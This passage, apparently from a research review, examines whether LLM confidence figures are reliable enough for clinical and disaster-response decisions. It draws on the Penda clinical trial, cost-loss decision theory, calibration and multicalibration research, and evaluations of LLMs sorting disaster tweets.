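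*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that measured treatment failure, which matters more to patients than the quality of notes. The trial randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit to patients. One of its researchers told Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Expert reviewers who assessed the notes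 did judge diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often when clinicians had the tool.

To examine reliance, the trial also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered their response unjustified in 716. Under-reliance was therefore a much bigger problem than over-reliance, at least for red alerts. A second signal, showing how sure the model was of its advice, might have helped clinicians spot the 42 alerts with unsafe or inappropriate advice, since the colour did not distinguish them from the rest. It could also have given clinicians more reason to follow the good advice, but the trial did not test this.

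Even a coarse signal can help. Vyonne Njeri, a clinician at Penda, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert could help without getting the diagnosis right because it prompted a check that took a few seconds with a stethoscope. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and says the rest is seldom wrong.

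### Confidence levels in a situation room

While AI Consult looks for mistakes in a clinician's work, a system designed by the humanitarian organisation iMMAP is meant to express doubt about its own conclusions. *From Data to Decisions* (Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner, 2026) describes an "AI Situation Room" for disaster management, built around an LLM-based forecasting system called AISHA. It scans varied sources, organises the evidence and compares the sources. It then generates alternative interpretations, assigns confidence levels and lists the assumptions behind them. Human analysts review the work at critical stages.

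Listing alternative readings could be as useful as giving confidence levels. When two villages share a name, a model can pick the wrong one every time. If it had to list other readings, an analyst might see both villages and call someone who knows which road is flooded. Stating the assumptions would similarly help with outdated records, provided they include the date of the data.

iMMAP has piloted the system in disasters and other crises. Pizzini and colleagues, who work there, say that the results indicate less cognitive overload for analysts and judgements that are easier to trace. They give no measurements of either, and they do not say how often interpretations with a given confidence level proved correct. The design therefore shows that an organisation can build confidence levels into its routine, but whether anyone should rely on them remains open. To find out, iMMAP could save each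 forecast with its confidence level and check it against events. This would work for "the river will flood this district by Friday" but less well for "this district has the greatest needs", since people may still disagree about the answer afterwards.

### What case reports leave out

People notice striking failures more than ordinary successes. The Idaho map made the news partly because the invented names were funny, and the AI Incident Database (2026) lists coverage of it from several outlets, so one mistake can look like many. Less striking failures also go unreported. Bittle reports that most emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, although experts think its use is already pervasive, and an employee who breaks the rule has little reason to report a near miss. Charlotin says that the court database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in filings.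 Its 2,184 decisions would be a rate of about 22% out of 10,000 filings prepared with AI, but only about 0.02% out of ten million.

Case reports also lack a comparison group. The Alabama emergency manager might have drawn a poor graphic by hand, and Bittle notes that people often write alerts in jargon and leave out information. In the Penda trial, treatment failed for 102 patients whose clinicians used an LLM and for 94 in a group of nearly the same size whose clinicians did not. A reporter who knew only the first figure could easily be misled into thinking the tool had done serious harm.

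Some reports are wrong about the cause. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026) links the Seattle prompts to at least one wrongful death lawsuit. But the only such lawsuit that Beekman describes concerns a woman who waited more than ten hours for an ambulance in 2022, the year before the live prompts began.

Reports seldom record what confidence the system stated, if any, which is their most serious gap as evidence about confidence. They also overrepresent errors that nobody caught. If a chatbot had expressed doubt about a sting jet and the emergency manager had then called a meteorologist, there would have been no wrong graphic to report. Collections of incidents therefore can't show how often LLMs give useful warnings or how often people heed them.

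An agency could collect better evidence by copying Penda's shadow mode. In a flood centre, an LLM would sort incoming messages while the staff worked as usual without seeing the results, so no rescue would depend on the model. Software would save the model's choice of queue, its confidence and the queue the staff chose, and someone would later establish where each message had belonged. A busy night with 1,000 messages would provide enough data for a rough reliability diagram.

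## What a decision-maker needs from a probability

An agency may find that the answers a model gives with 80% confidence are right 70% of the time. Whether that ten-point gap matters depends on how its staff use the confidence figure. Weather forecasters have worked on this problem since the 1920s, because a probability of frost or flood is useful only to someone who has to choose between taking precautions and waiting.

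### The cost-loss rule

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out the standard model. Protection costs *C* whether or not the event comes, and it prevents a loss *L* that the event would otherwise cause. Take all the occasions on which the event has probability *p*. Protecting costs *C* on each of them. Waiting costs *L* on a share *p* of them and nothing on the rest, which averages *pL*. Protecting is therefore cheaper when

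$$C < pL, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

The ratio *C*/*L* is the action threshold. Suppose that evacuating a district costs 1 unit and that a flood would cost 20 if the residents were still at home. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5%. An agency that follows the rule will order many unnecessary evacuations. If the true probability is 6% each time, on average 94 out of 100 evacuations are followed by no flood, but all 100 evacuations together cost 100 units, and the other six floods would have cost 120 had the residents stayed.

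Thresholds this low seem to be common. Richardson lists cost-loss ratios from earlier studies of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) cites values for colorectal cancer detection that imply a threshold of about 1.1%. People with a lot to lose therefore need accurate probabilities at the low end of the scale, where the difference between 2% and 8% looks small.

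A duty officer can use the same rule to decide which of an LLM's outputs to check. Reading a message takes about a minute, while leaving a trapped family in the "no action" queue could lead to deaths. If the officer considers that mistake 1,000 times worse than spending the minute, any message with more than a 0.1% chance of being such a mistake is worth reading. The officer then needs confidence figures that distinguish 99.95% from 99.5%, which a model can't provide if it states its confidence in multiples of five.

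A yes/no warning is a poor substitute for a probability because it applies one threshold to everybody. Richardson compared yes/no forecasts of rain five days ahead with probabilities from an ensemble, a set of runs of one weather model from slightly different starting points. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts from the yes/no version. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit from it, and this would include the evacuation, which has a ratio of 0.05. The probabilities helped every kind of user more, since each could apply their own threshold. Seattle's dispatchers apparently see either a prompt or nothing, so they are in the same position as the users of yes/no forecasts.

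The rule also shows what discrimination is worth. Suppose floods follow 4% of storms. With a calibrated model that gives 4% every time, the agency will never evacuate and will pay 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 per storm, as it would have done with no model. Now suppose a second model says 15% for a fifth of the storms and 1.25% for the rest, and is right about both. The agency evacuates for the first group and waits for the second, at an average cost of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Forecasters express this as relative economic value,

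$$V = \frac{E_{\text{base}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{base}} - E_{\text{perfect}}},$$

where *E* is the average expense and the base is the better of always and never protecting. Perfect forecasts would cost 0.04 per storm, so the second model's value is 0.4/0.76, or about 53%, and the first model's is zero. Weather researchers still use this score, for example in *GenCast* (2023) and *MW-Nowcast* (2026). Developers of LLMs could report it too, if they knew what their users' errors cost.

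The rule simplifies real evacuations in ways that change the threshold. If only half the residents leave when told to, the order prevents only half the loss, and the threshold doubles to 10%. The rule also minimises average expense, while an emergency manager may care more about avoiding one ruinous season. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works through 30 daily forecasts of a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. A forecaster who wants the lowest average loss should accept false warnings on 8% of the safe days, but one who wants to limit losses in the worst months should accept them on 23%. Users lose trust after several false alarms, however, and *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds a penalty for that.

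The agency has to make these judgements about values and behaviour. Once it has a threshold, it can work out which errors in the model's probabilities would hurt it.

### Errors near the threshold

Suppose a model gives a 2% chance of flooding to districts where the true frequency is 8%. The agency waits, because 2% is below its 5% threshold. Waiting costs 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 on average, and evacuating would have cost 1. Over 100 such cases, the agency loses 60 units more than if it had evacuated, which is the cost of three floods.

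Other errors do no harm because they don't change the decision. If the true frequency were 4%, the model's 2% would still be wrong by a factor of two, but the agency would be right to wait. If the model gives 60% and the true frequency is 90%, the error is 30 points, but the agency evacuates either way. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give a similar example about umbrellas. Half of the forecasts give a 40% chance of rain when the truth is 20%, and the other half give 60% when the truth is 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 20 points, a very poor score, but someone who takes an umbrella at 50% or more makes the same choices as with perfect forecasts. Someone with a 30% threshold would be worse off, because they would carry an umbrella on the 40% days, when the true chance of rain is only 20%.

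A low ECE can likewise hide an error that causes large losses. Suppose that 950 of a model's 1,000 forecasts are exactly right, and the other 50 are 2% when the true probability is 8%. The ECE is 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, which would look excellent in any evaluation. But on average four of those 50 districts flood without having been evacuated. The agency loses 80 units, when evacuating all 50 districts would have cost 50 units.

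Hu and Wu note that a user loses at most twice the ECE per decision to miscalibration, on a scale where the best and worst outcomes are one unit apart. In the flood example they are 20 units apart, so the limit is 2 × 0.003 × 20 = 0.12 units per forecast, or 120 over 1,000 forecasts. The actual loss was 30. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also describes ECE as a loose upper bound. The bound grows with the severity of the worst outcome, so it is less reassuring for large decisions. If an unprotected flood caused a loss of 2,000 units instead of 20, the same ECE would allow losses of up to 12,000 units over 1,000 forecasts.

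An agency that expects some miscalibration can adjust its threshold. Rothblum and Yona ask which threshold keeps the worst possible regret smallest, where regret is the extra cost compared with the best threshold in hindsight. Let *t* be the ordinary threshold and suppose that no figure the model gives is wrong by more than *a*. For thresholds in the lower half of the scale, their answer is

$$\hat t = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } a \le t \\ 2t - a & \text{if } t \le a \le 2t \\ 0 & \text{if } a \ge 2t. \end{cases}$$

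With *t* = 5%, the agency should keep its threshold if the model's errors are at most five percentage points. It should lower the threshold to 4% if the errors could be six points, and evacuate whatever probability the model gives if they could be ten. Larger possible errors favor evacuation because evacuating just before a flood saves 19 units net, while a needless evacuation wastes 1.

This protects against some bad cases but has a drawback. A threshold of 4% would not have helped the districts to which the model gave a 2% probability, although the error there was exactly six points. If the error is ten points, the model is useless for this decision because its estimate no longer affects what the agency does. The same error would be tolerable for a decision with a threshold of 50%, so the acceptable level of calibration error depends on the decision.

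### Averages that hide a group

Suppose an LLM sorts 700 posts after an earthquake, 600 in one language and 100 in another. It sorts 95% of the first group and 60% of the second correctly, and it states 90% confidence for every post. It makes 30 + 40 = 70 errors, so it is right exactly 90% of the time and its ECE is zero. But the second language accounts for a seventh of the posts and more than half of the errors. An officer who rereads posts with more than a 20% chance of being wrong would skip the second group, where the chance is 40%, because the stated confidence implies a chance of only 10%.

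In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) discuss this kind of problem in decisions about individuals, such as lending. They point out that a lender can give every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying. These predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community, but they hurt its well-qualified members.

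Their remedy is multicalibration, or calibration within groups. Choose a collection of groups $\mathcal{G}$ and a tolerance *a*. Leaving aside a small allowance for rare figures, the system is multicalibrated if

$$\bigl|\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p,\ \text{case in } G) - p\,\bigr| \le a$$

for every group *G* in the collection and every confidence value *p* that the system uses. The groups can overlap. A flood centre might include each language, each district, each type of request and some combinations, such as medical requests in Spanish.

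The collection can't include every possible group. One such group is exactly the posts the model gets wrong, and calibration within it would require the model to have no confidence in any of its wrong answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict the collection to groups that a limited computation can pick out from the data available at the time. This allows a group such as "posts in Haitian Creole under ten words" but excludes "posts that we later found to be wrong".

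Multicalibration requires many more labelled cases when some groups are small. In the simplest version of the analysis, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the inverse sixth power of both the tolerance and the smallest group's share of the population. Halving that share would multiply the requirement by 64. Better algorithms reduce these powers, and a worst-case bound may overstate what an agency needs in practice. Still, the people whose language is rarest in the data will be the hardest to protect, and if an evaluation has too few of their messages to test them, the evaluators should report that.

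Calibration can also differ between stages of a task. Lin and colleagues tested LLM agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that averages over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. An agency that lets an agent work through a long dispatch sequence would need to check calibration separately for early and late steps.

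### Calibration for a set of decisions

Most users don't need perfect calibration for every outcome and every group. An agency with a few possible actions needs only the errors that affect those actions to be small. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines calibration in these terms.

Let $\hat p$ be the model's prediction, $\delta$ a rule that turns predictions into actions, and $\ell$ a loss function giving the cost of each action under each outcome. The prediction is decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if

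$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p))\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p))\bigr]$$

for every loss function in the set and every rule that would be best, going by the predictions, under one of them. On the left, $\hat Y$ is an imaginary outcome drawn from the model's own probabilities. On the right, *Y* is the real outcome. In other words, the cost that a user would calculate in advance from the predictions equals the cost that the user actually pays on average.

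If a model forecasts a 2% chance of flooding 100 times, the evacuation agency waits each time and expects two floods and a total loss of 40 units. If the true frequency is 8%, it gets eight floods and loses 160 units, so the model fails the test. A model that says 60% when the truth is 90% passes, because the agency evacuates and loses 1 unit either way. That model would fail if the set also included a hospital that loses 15 units by moving its intensive-care patients and 20 if a flood comes and it hasn't moved them. The hospital's threshold is 75%, so it would wait at 60% when it ought to move the patients.

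Decision calibration gives users two guarantees. They can't do better on average by switching to a rule designed for another loss function in the set, and they know in advance the average loss from their decisions. The second helps an agency that must set a budget or staff a night shift before it knows the outcomes. Both guarantees concern averages over many cases, as Zhao and colleagues warn, so they don't apply to a particular district or family. They also cover only people who act on the prediction alone.

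The definition also shows a weakness in ordinary confidence figures. Zhao and colleagues prove that calibrated confidence in a system's top answer is equivalent to decision calibration for one narrow type of choice, in which the user either accepts the answer or says "I don't know", and all wrong answers are equally harmful. The duty officer's errors vary in how much harm they do. Suppose the LLM assigns a message to the road crew with 90% confidence. If the other 10% is on "shelter request", the officer can accept the assignment. If it is on "people trapped", somebody should read the message now. The officer therefore needs a probability for each queue, or at least for the dangerous ones, rather than a single confidence figure.

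Zhao and colleagues introduced decision calibration mainly to save data. The number of cases needed for full calibration can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, but it grows only polynomially if users choose among a limited number of actions. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration can still require too much computation, even for users with only two actions. This limit should matter less to a flood centre with five queues than to a system with thousands of categories. The flood centre's harder problem is specifying how bad each kind of error would be.

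### When the person has other information

The officer may also have information that the model lacks, such as a river camera, a phone call from a colleague or long experience of the town. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that calibration doesn't guarantee that the officer can simply combine this information with the model's.

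They assume that a rational person's trust rises with confidence. For example, someone who would evacuate at given levels of their own confidence and the model's would also evacuate if both were higher. They prove that in infinitely many situations, everyone who behaves this way makes worse decisions than the information allows, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative. This can happen even if the model's probability is the best possible given the data it receives.

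In a small example, the model has rated 300 districts at either 4% or 8%, and the threshold is still 5%. Before seeing the ratings, the officer looked at the cameras and was more worried about half of the districts than about the rest.

| Officer | Model | Districts | Floods | True frequency | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less worried | 4% | 100 | 1 | 1% | Wait |
| Less worried | 8% | 50 | 6 | 12% | Evacuate |
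| More worried | 4% | 100 | 7 | 7% | Evacuate |
| More worried | 8% | 50 | 2 | 4% | Wait |

The model is perfectly calibrated, because eight of the 200 districts at 4% flooded and so did eight of the 100 at 8%. The officer's worry is also informative, since 6% of the districts that worried the officer more flooded, compared with 4.7% of the others. But the policy with the lowest total loss is to evacuate when exactly one of the two signals is high and to wait when both are. Hardly anyone would follow that policy. An officer who evacuates in the second and third rows will surely evacuate in the fourth, for a total loss of 220 units when 210 was possible. The pattern could arise if both signals respond to the same harmless thing, such as an underpass that fills with water in every storm.

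Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human alignment. The model's confidence is aligned with the person's if the true frequency never falls when both confidences rise or stay the same. The fourth row breaks this condition because its true frequency is lower than those of the second and third. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that under perfect alignment there is a best policy in which trust rises with confidence, so a person who acts sensibly has a chance of finding it. If alignment is only approximate, the loss is at most proportional to the size of the violation.

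The result depends on several conditions:

- The outcome is yes or no, and so is the decision. A choice among five queues is outside the proof, as is a sequence of linked decisions.
- For each outcome, the right action must be worth more than the wrong one. The 2023 proof also requires acting to be worth more when the event happens than when it doesn't, which the evacuation narrowly fails because it costs 1 either way. A 2026 paper drops that requirement for the case of perfect alignment.
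- The person aims for the best average result and forms an opinion, at one of a few distinct levels, before seeing the model's figure.

One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, with cases grouped by the person's own confidence. The agency would calibrate the model separately on cases that worried the officer more and cases that worried the officer less. In the table, the model's 8% would then become 12% when the officer is less worried and 4% when the officer is more worried. The agency would first have to record the officer's view of every message, which is difficult with an hour for 1,000 messages.

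The theorem proves that bad combinations exist, but not that they are common or cause large losses. The loss in the table is under 5%. Still, experiments reported in the 2023 paper and *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) suggest that closer alignment goes with better decisions.

Alignment may also make a system easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies someone who improves through repeated decisions. Without alignment, a person with three levels of worry and 20 possible confidence figures may have to learn what to do in each of 60 combinations. With perfect alignment, they need only three cut-offs, one for each level of worry. The analysis assumes that the person learns the true outcome of every case, which is reasonable for floods, since they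 are visible whether or not the agency evacuated, but not for messages in a "no action" queue that nobody opens.

### How many cases a claim of high confidence needs

High-stakes decisions often depend on claims such as "these answers are at least 99% reliable", which take a lot of evidence to support. Suppose a tester checks *n* answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *r*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To rule out error rates of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs that chance to be no more than 5% when *r* is 1%:

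$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

The tester therefore needs 299 answers without an error. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons who haven't yet seen a certain complication: after *n* operations without it, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. For the duty officer's 0.1% threshold, that means about 3,000 messages without an error. If one error turns up, the number needed for the 1% claim rises from about 300 to about 475.

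Even good models often fail this test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error. To approve such models reliably, a tester needs a larger sample and a rule that allows a few errors.

The 299 cases must also come from the confidence level and group that the claim is about. If a language accounts for one post in seven, the agency has to collect about 2,100 posts to get 300 in that language, and more if only some of those are high-confidence cases. The calculation treats the cases as independent, but 300 messages from one flood may include 40 about the same street. A model that reads the street's name correctly once will probably do so every time, so the 300 messages provide less evidence than 300 independent cases would.

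An upper limit is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% limits can backfire when people use them in decision calculations to be cautious. For example, if reading a message is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 0.5%, an officer who uses the 1% limit will read every message. The likely error rate after 300 clean cases may be well below 0.5%, and the officer could have spent those hours on messages more likely to be wrong. The paper recommends considering the whole range of plausible rates and using all the available information, which here could include the model's record on similar messages.

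Low probabilities of rare events take even longer to check. If a model gives each of 50 districts a 2% chance of flooding, the agency should expect about one flood if the model is right and four if the true chance is 8%. But even at 8%, there is a 23% chance of two floods or fewer, and the agency would probably not suspect an error. It could take years to collect 50 such forecasts. A flood centre can test how well an LLM sorts messages far sooner than it can test the LLM's flood forecasts, because every message provides a result to check.

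### A new disaster

All of these tests use past cases, and the next disaster will differ from them. The LLM in the earlier example is right about 95% of posts in one language and 60% in another. After the first earthquake, the mix of posts was six to one, so its stated confidence of 90% was correct overall. If the next earthquake strikes a region where the two languages are equally common, the same model will still give 90% as its confidence but will be right 77.5% of the time.

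Multicalibration would solve that problem. A model that assigned 95% confidence to answers in the first language and 60% to those in the second would remain calibrated under any mix of the two. Multicalibration would not help if accuracy changed within a language, perhaps because people used unfamiliar place names or described a wildfire in words the model had mostly seen in posts about floods.

Medical studies show that distribution shift can lead to worse decisions. Rothblum and Yona cite a study by Collins and Altman of the Framingham risk score, which doctors use to predict heart disease. The score overestimated the risk for both women and men in UK general practice, enough to make it harmful at treatment thresholds of around 20% and above. Rothblum and Yona also used data on 2,159 patients with brain injuries to build a model that predicts death within six months. It was well calibrated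 overall but much worse calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, which was not an input to the model. For some thresholds, treating everyone or treating no one would have been better for these patients than following the model.

A more cautious threshold, set for an average error of 20 points, almost eliminated that harm. But in another experiment, planning for large errors that did not occur lost much of the model's benefit. These were simple statistical models, not LLMs, and a hospital's patients change less abruptly than the messages an emergency centre receives. The results support rechecking calibration in each new setting, but they don't indicate how large the errors would be in a disaster.

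Near the start of an event, an agency can make a first check within hours by having staff read 100 randomly chosen messages that the model marked "90%". They should find about ten errors if the model is still 90% accurate on such messages and about 22 if accuracy has fallen to 77.5%. A sample of this size can reveal a large shift in accuracy but cannot confirm 99% reliability.

### Confidence in single claims

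An LLM that summarises forty messages might write that five people, two of them children, are on the roof of 14 Mill Lane, that the water is rising and that nobody is hurt. An 80% confidence figure for the whole summary could mean that each of the five statements is about 96% certain, if their errors are independent, or that four are certain and the address is 80% certain. In the second case, the officer should call back to confirm the address before sending the only boat.

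*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument in general terms and proposes splitting each response into claims that a person can check separately, each with its own confidence. Its method reduced ECE on factual questions but had trouble with questions that contain a false premise. A caller who reports a collapse but names the wrong bridge would be giving the model a false premise.

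### Requirements that an agency can test

Together, these points suggest seven requirements for a confidence signal in a high-stakes decision. An agency can test each of them on saved outputs or in an exercise:

1. Its probabilities are right near the threshold. Staff write down the cost of each kind of error, work out the threshold, and compare stated and actual frequencies on both sides of it.
2. They are right within groups, including languages, districts and types of request. Where a group has too few cases to test, the evaluation says so.
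3. They stay right in a new event. Testers hold back whole disasters, not random messages from the same one, and staff repeat a small check when an event begins.
4. Low confidence picks out the errors. The test is how many serious errors remain after staff have read as many of the least certain outputs as they have time for.
5. Each claim that could change the decision has its own figure, so that doubt about an address doesn't disappear into an average.
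6. Local staff have verified the figures with their own messages, software settings and prompts, using enough cases to support the level of confidence they intend to rely on.
7. People make better decisions with the signal than without it, under realistic time pressure and with the other information they would normally have.

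## Tests of model confidence on disaster tasks

An agency that can check only some of an LLM's outputs needs the model's confidence to be low where the model is wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection* (dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025) tests this most directly on disaster messages, using tweets from 16 disasters. The researchers gave four models two sorting tasks of 3,000 tweets each. In the aid task, the model decided whether a tweet was useful for humanitarian aid. In the category task, it chose among five categories: caution and advice; damage to infrastructure; injured or dead people; rescue and donations; and sympathy. The researchers used existing human labels as the correct answers.

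The four models, all from 2024, were OpenAI's GPT-4o, its cheaper version GPT-4o-mini, and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. After labeling each tweet, the model received a second prompt for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the label was correct. The check set was the 20% of tweets with the lowest probabilities, a size meant to match the time a disaster manager could spare. The study assumed that a reviewer would correct every error in the check set and calculated the combined accuracy of the model and reviewer, but no one actually reviewed the tweets.

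### How many errors the check set catches

Checking the 20% of tweets a model was least certain about worked better than checking a random 20% in 58 of the 64 combinations of model and disaster. It worked equally well in five and worse in one, Mistral on a cyclone in Vanuatu. The table averages the study's results over the disasters in each task. The last column, calculated from those averages, gives the share of the model's errors that were among the checked tweets. Checking a random 20% would catch 20% of the errors.

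| Task and model | Model alone | With random checks | With least certain checked | Best possible | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid: GPT-4o | 74% | 79% | 87% | 93% | 50% |
| Aid: GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 86% | 90% | 99% | 42% |
| Aid: Llama | 73% | 78% | 80% | 93% | 25% |
| Aid: Mistral | 69% | 75% | 77% | 89% | 26% |
| Category: GPT-4o | 91% | 93% | 97% | 100% | 62% |
| Category: GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 92% | 95% | 100% | 50% |
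| Category: Llama | 82% | 85% | 88% | 99% | 32% |
| Category: Mistral | 71% | 77% | 82% | 90% | 39% |

The confidence figures from OpenAI's models were clearly useful, while Llama's were only slightly better than chance on the aid task. Differences of a point or two mean little, because a few of the published numbers can't be right. For example, GPT-4o's result for an earthquake in Pakistan is one point higher than the maximum given in the same table.

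Suppose an LLM sorts 1,000 messages and gets 150 wrong, and a duty officer can check 200 of the 1,000.

| Which 200 the officer checks | Errors corrected | Errors left | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 120 | 88% |
| A check set containing 80 errors | 80 | 70 | 93% |
| A perfect ranking | 150 | 0 | 100% |

A check set of 200 messages that contains 80 of the 150 errors catches 53% of them, which is typical of the OpenAI models in the study. An officer checking at random would have to read about 533 messages to catch as many. At a minute per message, the ranking saves about five and a half hours.

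But 70 of the 800 unread messages, or nearly 9%, are still in the wrong queue. An officer who thinks a message is worth reading if it has a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake would have to keep reading, and the errors would fall only slowly. When dela Cruz and colleagues varied the size of the check set, they found no obvious best size. Nearly all the models reached full accuracy only when the reviewer checked every tweet, so some errors must have had very high confidence figures.

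A test outside disaster work supports the same conclusion. *Pinocchio* (2026) estimates confidence for models whose internal workings the user can't see. In its help-desk scenario, reviewers who checked the least certain answers first still had to check 79% of all answers to bring the system to 95% accuracy.

Accuracy can also be a misleading target. In the aid task, 84% of the tweets about the California earthquake had the same label, so a program that gave every tweet that label would have been 84% accurate but useless for sorting. None of the four models did better than 84%, even after the imaginary reviewer had corrected the least certain fifth of their labels.

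The researchers also looked at some of the check sets and found that the tweets commonly contained several kinds of information, such as damage and an appeal for donations, and so fitted more than one category. This is a sensible reason for doubt, but it may have little to do with danger. If either queue would get the message to someone who can help, the officer gains nothing by checking it. Allowing two labels per message might free much of the check set for errors that matter more.

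### Asking for the whole list at once

To avoid using a separate prompt for each tweet, Dela Cruz and colleagues gave the model lists of 25, 50 or 100 labelled tweets and asked it to identify the 20% whose labels were most likely to be wrong. In principle, the model could then also compare the tweets with one another.

The models often returned too many or too few tweets, repeated some, or changed their ID codes or grammar. Shuffling the list changed the selection, even though the researchers had turned off randomness in the models' output. They measured agreement between shuffles with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. GPT-4o's highest score was 0.72, for floods in India with lists of 50 tweets, but it scored only 0.16 for floods in Maryland with lists of 100. Many of the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to zero.

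With lists of 100 tweets, GPT-4o matched or beat its own tweet-by-tweet selection for all six disasters in the aid task, but it usually did worse in the category task. The list selections came from a majority vote over up to ten shuffled prompts, which cancels much of the saving from using lists. Speed is not a strong reason to prefer lists, because the officer's reading time is a much tighter limit. Llama took 18.4 seconds to rate 100 tweets one at a time, so 1,000 would take about three minutes.

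### The messages that matter most

The category task was easier than classifying a real message feed. Dela Cruz and colleagues dropped the labels "other relevant information" and "not humanitarian" because these had proved too hard for the models in early trials. They also kept only categories that appeared in every selected disaster, which left no category for requests and urgent needs.

In *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*, Ativo, Tran and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o is weak on these categories. They tested it on tweets about ten disasters, from the same collection as the category task, with up to ten categories per disaster. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the tweets in a category and seldom puts others there. GPT-4o scored 0.885 on injured or dead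 people but only 0.526 on requests or urgent needs. It still did better overall than the newer GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1.

Ativo and colleagues report calibration results for small classifiers, but not for GPT-4o itself. Most of the classifiers learned from a few hand-labelled tweets and many unlabelled ones. With 25 labelled tweets per category, the most accurate method had an average F1 of 0.631 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.122, while another had an F1 of 0.611 and an ECE of 0.057. An agency that plans to act on the confidence figures might well prefer the second method, which has less than half the calibration error and an F1 only 0.02 lower.

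More training data did not always improve calibration. When a basic classifier went from five labelled tweets per category to 50, its F1 rose from 0.423 to 0.606, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.206 to 0.256. The labels must also come from the disaster in progress. For most of these events, 25 per category meant labelling 225 tweets, which would take nearly four hours at a minute each. The computing is cheap by comparison, at an estimated $36 per disaster for the method that uses GPT-4o's labels.

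### Rating the plausibility of earthquake reports

A social media post can be sorted into the right category and still be false. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) describes a system that rates how plausible each post is. The system gives an LLM the post, its time and place, and a summary from PAGER, a US Geological Survey system that quickly estimates an earthquake's shaking, the number of people exposed and the likely losses. The LLM rates the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The system runs the LLM three times with different amounts of randomness and averages the results.

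The system then sorts the posts into four groups by high or low plausibility and high or low confidence, and can write a separate report on each group. An analyst could use the plausible, high-confidence posts to brief colleagues and send someone to verify the plausible, low-confidence ones. The paper describes its data as more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes between 2014 and 2021, but its table of results covers only 28,681. The system used gemma-2-9b-it, a small open model from Google.

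Douglas and colleagues measured how much the ratings varied using entropy, which is zero if every post gets the same rating and rises as the ratings spread out. The plausibility ratings had an entropy of 0.89 to 1.82 bits, depending on the earthquake. Random ratings from 1 to 5 would have about 2.32 bits, the maximum, so variation is not evidence that the ratings are right. The researchers also showed that reports on different groups often differed in content, but random grouping could also produce some difference. They did not check the confidence figures against ground truth, and they state that factual accuracy was outside the study's scope.

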